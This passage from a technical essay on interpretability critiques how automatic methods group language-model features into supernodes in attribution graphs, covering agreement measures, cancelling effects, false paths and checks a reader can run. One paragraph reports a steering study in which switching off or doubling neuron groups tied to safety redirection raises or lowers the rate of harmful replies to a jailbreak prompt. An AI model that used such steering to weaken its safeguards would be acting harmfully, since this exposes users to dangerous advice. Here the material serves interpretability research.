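The model and the expert did equally well on inputs, and the model did clearly better on outputs. The expert did better on some groups, such as the inputs of "say Austin", where the expert's correlation was 0.665 and the model's was 0.437.

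The comparison favours the model in two ways. First, the model's score on each group is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same measure the table reports. A person who wrote 20 descriptions and kept the one with the highest correlation would also score higher. Second, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the output descriptions and made the predictions from them, so it may predict better from wording like its own. Both advantages inflate the gap on outputs, though neither is likely to explain all of it.

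The groups were fixed before the test began, so the test provides no evidence about whether ADAG would have formed them. It does show that a model can label a good group about as well as an expert can, which is useful because labelling takes much of an analyst's time. Arora and colleagues tested the clustering itself with measures such as the silhouette score and the share of opposing pairs, which don't involve an analyst's groups.

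### Counting the pairs that two groupings agree on

None of these papers measures whether its method and an analyst group the same features together. Cao and colleagues come closest by comparing their Dallas groups with a hand-made version from Neuronpedia. They report that the two are similar, but they judge this by eye. In Cao and colleagues' version, the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then through features about government and US courts, and then to "Austin". It isn't clear from inspection whether the government and court features are an analyst's "capital" group under another name or a different group.

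Cao and colleagues plotted how features in one layer of Gemma-2-2B respond to all 100 sums of two single digits, so that volunteers could see what each feature does. The volunteers then ranked the matches that different methods proposed for 100 features, without knowing which method had proposed each match. They ranked the optimal-transport matches well above the others. This is good evidence that the distance agrees with human judgment on one kind of feature in one layer. But supernodes also depend on where the clustering stops merging, which the volunteers didn't see.

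The standard way to compare two groupings is to go through every pair of items and ask whether both groupings treat the pair in the same way. Suppose an analyst divides five features into {a, b, c} and {d, e}, while a method produces {a, b} and {c, d, e}. Five features make ten pairs:

- Both groupings put a with b, and d with e. That makes two agreements.
- Both separate a from d, a from e, b from d and b from e. That makes four more.
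- They disagree about a and c, b and c, c and d, and c and e.

The automatic and analyst groupings agree on 6 of the 10 pairs, so their Rand index is 0.6. All four disagreements come from the placement of c.

A score of 0.6 sounds better than it is. Two random divisions of five features into a group of three and a group of two agree on 5.2 pairs on average. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by measuring how far the agreement gets from chance towards a perfect match:

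(6 − 5.2) / (10 − 5.2) = 0.17

The correction matters even more for real graphs. Analysts typically make about seven groups of five features. Two random groupings of that shape would agree on about 79% of pairs, because both put most pairs in different groups. Birardi and Paulo use the adjusted index, but they compare their four roles with the output of clustering algorithms, not with an analyst's grouping.

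Comparing groupings is harder in attribution graphs because the analyst and the method leave different features ungrouped. Treating the ungrouped features as one large group would make any two groupings look alike. In a graph of 585 features, an analyst who groups 34 and a pipeline that groups 27 would agree on at least 80% of pairs of features even if they had no grouped feature in common. It is better to report both the share of the features the analyst grouped that the method also grouped, and the adjusted Rand index on the features that both grouped.

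It is also worth reporting whether each disagreement is a split or a merge. In the five-feature example, the method splits two of the four pairs that the analyst merged, and merges two of the six pairs that the analyst kept apart. A wrong split gives the reader an extra box to look at, while a wrong merge can hide a step in the model's computation. On "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", the pipeline's finer groups would lower its adjusted Rand index, although a reader might well prefer them.

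Even a good measure of overlap would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how well two analysts agree with each other. A method with an adjusted Rand index of 0.5 against an analyst's groups would be as good as a second analyst if two analysts who grouped the same graph separately also scored 0.5 against each other, but poor if they scored 0.9. Birardi's 2025 paper states that manual analysis gives inconsistent categories across researchers and suggests measuring the agreement between human and automatic labels, but it provides no figures.

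The missing measurements would take little work. At one to two hours per graph, a second analyst could annotate all 15 reference graphs in 15 to 30 hours. The first analysts' groups and the data from Patel and colleagues are already public, so measuring their overlap needs no new annotation. Arora and colleagues could make a comparison even more easily, since they have both hand-made groups and ADAG's groups for the Dallas question in the same model. The group names already suggest one disagreement, as the hand-made version has separate groups for "Dallas" and "Texas", while ADAG has a single group called "Dallas Texas".

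## When merging hides distinct mechanisms

A wrong merge can do more harm than a wrong split, because merging features also merges their edges. The diagram then has one edge from each source to the whole supernode and one edge from the supernode to each target. The reader can't tell which member an edge belongs to, and the supernode can appear to do something that none of its members does.

### Effects that cancel

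Suppose two features fire on "Dallas". One adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the other subtracts 3. If the software adds signed weights, the merged node's edge to "Austin" is 3 − 3 = 0, and the diagram shows no link between the group and the answer. If it adds absolute values, the edge is 6, which looks like one strong effect. Either way, the reader can't see that two large effects oppose each other.

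An intervention on the whole group won't reveal this, because switching off both features leaves the "Austin" logit unchanged. The features still matter, because on a question about Houston perhaps only one of them fires, and the logit then moves by 3.

Arora and colleagues keep opposing neurons apart partly because mixing them dilutes a group's steering effect. But their measure of how often a group mixes them counts a pair only if the two neurons have opposite signs on every candidate output. Two neurons that contribute +3 and −3 to "Austin" but each add 0.1 to "Dallas" don't count, so a group can score zero and still contain neurons that cancel on the answer.

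### Paths that don't exist

Merging can also create paths that the original graph lacks. On the Dallas prompt, suppose a Texas feature gets all its input from "Dallas" and drives only "say Austin", while a capital feature gets all its input from "capital" and drives only "say a capital". If a method puts both features in one "state capital" group, the diagram shows four paths instead of two, because both tokens feed the group and the group feeds both later nodes.

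If each feature receives 1 unit and passes on 1 unit, the strengths are:

| Source | Real path to "say Austin" | Real path to "say a capital" | Merged path to "say Austin" | Merged path to "say a capital" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "capital" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The merged diagram preserves the total reaching each later node but gets every individual path wrong. It also falsely implies that suppressing "Dallas" should weaken "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Dallas" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using their hand-made groups, and found little effect on "say a capital".

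The number of false paths can grow quickly with group size. If five members each had their own source and target, the diagram would show 25 paths where only 5 exist. Groups in Patel and colleagues' whole-graph run averaged 26 members, which would give 676 paths instead of 26 in the worst case. Members of a real group share many neighbours, so the actual number of false paths should be far smaller.

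### When merging is exact

Some merges lose nothing. Let u(i,j) be how much source j adds to member i, and let v(k,i) be how much each unit of member i adds to target k. The true effect of source j on target k through the group is

effect(j→k) = Σ_i v(k,i) · u(i,j)

A merged node has only one incoming weight p(j) for each source and one outgoing weight q(k) for each target, so the diagram can only represent effects of the form q(k) · p(j). Either of two conditions guarantees that such weights exist:

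- **Shared inputs.** Every member has the same pattern of inputs, up to a scaling factor c(i), so u(i,j) = c(i) · p(j). The effect is then p(j) · Σ_i c(i) · v(k,i).
- **Shared outputs.** Every member has the same pattern of outputs, up to a scaling factor, so v(k,i) = c(i) · q(k). The effect is then q(k) · Σ_i c(i) · u(i,j).

The Texas and capital features meet neither condition. Ameisen and colleagues grouped three "Digital" features because all three excite the same later nodes, which comes close to meeting the second condition. Copies of one feature at neighbouring tokens usually come close to meeting both.

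The conditions resemble the requirement in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. Intervening on the detailed model and then summarizing must give the same result as summarizing the intervention and applying it to the simple model. Suppose a group's value is the sum of its two members' activations, and a researcher sets them to 2 and 0, then to 0 and 2. The group's value is 2 both times. If the members have identical outputs, both settings affect later nodes in the same way, and the summary works. With the Texas and capital features, the first setting drives "say Austin" and the second drives "say a capital", so no single number can represent the pair.

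Shared inputs give a weaker guarantee. The members rise and fall together when the sources change, so the diagram correctly predicts the effect of intervening on a source, but it can fail when someone changes one member alone. An exact merge can therefore still hide cancellation. The two opposing "Dallas" features share their inputs, so merging them is exact and their effects correctly sum to zero, but the diagram no longer shows the opposing effects that produce the zero.

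Birardi and Paulo cite the theory of causal abstraction, but they don't think their pipeline can fully identify the hidden variables that the model uses.

Even a good merge can't represent an intervention that switches off one member and leaves the others on, because the algebra assumes that every feature stays on the same side of its threshold. The usual edge weights can also be wrong. Suppose one member has an activation of 9 and gets all its input from source A, while another has an activation of 1 and gets all its input from source B. If both affect later nodes equally per unit of activation, A accounts for 90% of the group's effect. The rule of Ameisen and colleagues averages the members' input shares without regard to activation, so it gives A and B edges of 0.5 each. Weighting each member by its effect on the later nodes would fix this.

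### Two ways to add, one group for numbers

Addition is a clear example of how groups can look coherent but miss the mechanism. In earlier circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues found that a model adds two numbers along parallel pathways, one that computes the last digit exactly and another that estimates the size of the sum. For 47 + 38, the first pathway gives a number ending in 5 and the second gives a number in the eighties, so the answer must be 85.

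The two pathways respond to different inputs and promote different outputs. The last-digit features would raise 75, 85 and 95, and the rough-size features would raise 84, 85 and 86. If a diagram shows only the edge to "85", both pathways look like support for the right answer. After a merge, the diagram shows the digits leading to one number group, which leads to "85". A model that had memorized the sum could produce the same diagram.

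The groups that GPT-5 mini formed on sums of two- and three-digit numbers come close to this. Patel and colleagues had a language model sort their names by type:

| Type of name | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt, such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens" | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
| Other | 103 | 5% |
| A mechanism of arithmetic | 12 | 1% |

Therefore, at most 12 of the roughly 200 diagrams can contain a group named for a mechanism. One printed diagram has a group called "plus as 'at least'", apparently for the sense in "50+". Because the groups still scored 87% on feature detection, Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

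The count is based on group names, so a group called "digit tokens" might contain the right features under a poor label. The problem may start with the feature descriptions, because a last-digit feature and a rough-size feature could both have top texts full of numbers, and five such texts aren't enough to tell which sums activate each one.

The test prompts may also be part of the problem. In the two printed examples, Gemma-2-2B outputs "5" after "114+405=" and "1" after "60+90=", which are only the first digits of 519 and 150. The hundreds digits already determine the 5, so a pathway for the last digit would contribute little to that prediction. Lindsey and colleagues found the two pathways in a different model, and Patel and colleagues don't report checking whether the ungrouped Gemma features contain both.

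Gemma does have features that respond to specific parts of a sum. The grids that Cao and colleagues plotted for their volunteers, with one row for each first number and one column for each second, show how a feature responds to all 100 single-digit sums. A feature for "the first number is 5" fills a single row. Other kinds of feature would make other shapes, as these made-up examples show:

| What the feature detects | Shape on the grid | Sums that activate it |
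|---|---|---|
| The first number is 5 | One row | 10 |
| The sum ends in 5 | Two diagonals, for 5 and 15 | 10 |
| The sum is between 8 and 12 | A wide diagonal band | 43 |
| 6 and 9 in either order | Two cells | 2 |

All four could have the short description "maths" or "digits", but they are easy to tell apart on the grid. The first two overlap on only one sum, 5 + 0.

The volunteers preferred the optimal-transport matches, which is good evidence that comparing the texts on which features fire can reveal distinctions that a label such as "maths" misses. But a clustering algorithm that must produce a fixed number of groups could still merge the row feature with the diagonal ones.

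Cao and colleagues also kept only features that fire on 5 to 50 of the 100 sums. This is a reasonable way to drop dead and overly general features, but it also excludes any feature that stores a single fact such as 6 + 9. Exact last-digit addition may well depend on such features.

Using the grid as input to the grouping would be a more direct test. Software could run each feature in an addition graph on the 100 sums, merge features with similar grids, and then name the groups. This is close to probe prompting, but uses sums instead of sentences about Texas. ADAG's more specific addition groups, such as "sums near 42", also come from comparing neurons over many sums.

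### A rule against grammar

Features can also disappear from a diagram because a method leaves them ungrouped. Patel and colleagues' rule against grouping grammatical features sensibly removes a crowd of features for "of" and "is" on the Dallas question. But three of the 15 reference prompts depend on whether a verb agrees with its subject:

- "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are".
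- "The girl that the teacher sees" should continue with "is".
- "The girls that the teacher sees" should continue with "are".

In these prompts, the model has to make the verb agree with the subject despite another noun between them. A good diagram would include one group for a singular or plural subject and another that promotes the matching verb. But the instructions list "say 'is'" among groups that are never valid, which excludes the second group.

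The rules on grammatical groups are also inconsistent. The general rules make an exception if the prompt or output is about grammar. But the first phase has a "hard rule" against grammatical groups "under any circumstances", and the last phase dissolves any that remain unless the word is clearly central to the meaning.

If GPT-5 mini followed the hard rule, the prompts about the girl and the girls would probably get the same groups, for girls, teachers and seeing, even though the model answers them differently. The detection scores would hardly reflect the loss, because they test only the groups that exist. This looks easy to fix, because the pipeline already gives GPT-5 mini the model's three most likely next tokens and could drop the rule whenever these are mostly words such as "is" and "are".

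### Groups that mix roles

A supernode's name can also hide a mixture. In one of Birardi and Paulo's product swaps, the software suppressed the company features for Windows and amplified those for Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, to get the model to name the Oculus founder, Palmer Luckey. Instead, "Rift", the name of the company's headset, reached a probability of about 55% at the first token, while "Palmer" stayed near zero. The text that followed read like a product description. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the "company" supernodes in this set of questions encode product identity.

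They also warn that such explanations are hypotheses about extreme cases, but the averages are consistent with this one. Steering the company alone produced the right founder on only 9.1% of pairs, far below the rate at which steering the book alone produced the right author. The low rate could have other causes, since the model may know founders less well than authors. "Rift" is also a natural word after "Oculus", so even a pure company feature might promote it.

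Another failed swap was meant to make the model name Topeka, the capital of Kansas, instead of Vermont's capital. The model wrote "Kansas is Hutchinson", naming another city in the state. Birardi and Paulo think the "Kansas" group encodes cities in Kansas rather than its capital in particular, and say that changing the strength can't fix this kind of failure. But they also list the swap from Vermont to Kansas as an example of a different failure, in which Topeka's lead over the other capitals almost vanishes at lower strength. The swap alone therefore doesn't show whether the group caused the failure.

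Some effects in ADAG's jailbreak study are hard to reconcile with the labels. For each group, Arora and colleagues generated 50 replies with its activations set to zero and 50 with them doubled. Without steering, 28% of replies gave harmful advice.

| Group | Neurons | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | 23 | 12% | 90% |
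| "medication safety deflection" | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups have opposite effects when switched off and when doubled, as a group with one role should. Removing "Medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, the opposite of what its name suggests. Switching off "Unsafe pill advice framing" raised the rate of harmful advice, and perhaps doubling it did too, although a rise from 28% to 38% is close to the margin of error. This would be expected if some of its 38 neurons encourage the harmful answer and others discourage it. It isn't proof, because switching off that many neurons can disturb a model in other ways, and incoherent replies rose from 5% to 12%. Steering parts of the group separately would help distinguish these explanations.

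Probe prompting's four roles may also mix distinct mechanisms. Birardi and Paulo call the roles a deliberately coarse version of finer clusters. When they had an algorithm find about ten clusters instead of four, its agreement with the roles rose from 0.51 to 0.62 on the adjusted Rand index. Agreement would probably have fallen if the finer clusters cut across the roles, so the roles seem to combine most of these clusters whole rather than split them.

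The exception is the detector role, because of its fallback rule. One feature in layer 3 fires on "Island" in three probes about Rhode Island, with activations between 8 and 10. In another probe, it fires on "serving" at 8.4 and on "is" at 11.5, its strongest response. The software ignores function words when it names a detector, so it would put this feature in the same supernode as one that fires only on "Island".

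### A hypothesis about one prompt

Defenders of supernodes can reply that supernodes were never meant to be exact. Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses. They cite rhyming poems, where attribution graphs first suggested that a model plans its rhymes and later papers studied that planning in detail. A group also has to work only on the prompt being studied, so if two features play the same part in the Dallas question, it doesn't matter that they would play different parts in a question about Texas law.

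Leaving features unmerged isn't realistic either. The Dallas graph that Birardi and Paulo traced has 1,182 features, too many for a reader to follow. Pruning harder would shrink the graph, but Cao and colleagues note that it can remove important intermediate mechanisms. A merged mechanism at least stays in the graph, where a reader can find it by opening the group.

This defence works well for an analyst who forms a group, doubts it and tests it, but much less well for automatic screening, where nobody opens most of the groups. The judge that scored Patel and colleagues' 1,000 Wikipedia graphs saw the groups and a sample of individual feature descriptions. One of its five questions is about parallel computation, and the example in its instructions is addition's rough and exact pathways. On sums, the pipeline almost never produces groups with names that would let the judge recognize those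 pathways. A reader can correct a wrong hypothesis, but is unlikely to think of testing a mechanism that the diagram leaves out.

### Checks a reader can run

The first check is to compare the members' edges, which requires only the graph and no new model runs. If the members share none of their strongest inputs or outputs, the group probably contains false paths. The size of the error can be measured by computing each source's true effect on each target through the individual members and comparing it with the effect in the merged diagram. In the Texas and capital example, the four errors of 0.5 add up to 2, which is as large as the two real paths together.

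Cancellation needs its own check, because a merge can pass the first one and still hide it. For each output, divide the size of the members' combined effect by the sum of the sizes of their separate effects:

ratio = | Σ_i v_i | / Σ_i | v_i |

Here v_i is member i's total contribution to that output. Contributions of +3 and −3 give 0, +3, +2 and −1 give 0.67, and contributions that all have the same sign give 1. A low ratio means the group's net edge understates its members' individual contributions.

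The next step is to split the group in two and ablate (switch off) each half separately while watching the output. A random split can miss cancellation. Suppose a group has five features that each add 3 to a logit and five that each subtract 3. A random half contains two or three of each kind 79% of the time, so ablating it moves the logit by only 3, although the five features of one kind together contribute 15. It is better to put the features that promote the answer in one half and those that suppress it in the other. If the two ablations move the answer in opposite directions, the group should become two groups. For suspected false paths, it makes more sense to split by strongest input, then check whether each half affects all the later nodes that the diagram connects to the group.

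A final check is to change one thing in the prompt so that the answer changes, then group the new graph too. For example, replacing "keys" with "key" in "The keys on the cabinet" should turn "are" into "is". If both grouped graphs have the same groups and edges, the grouping has hidden the part of the mechanism that changed the answer.
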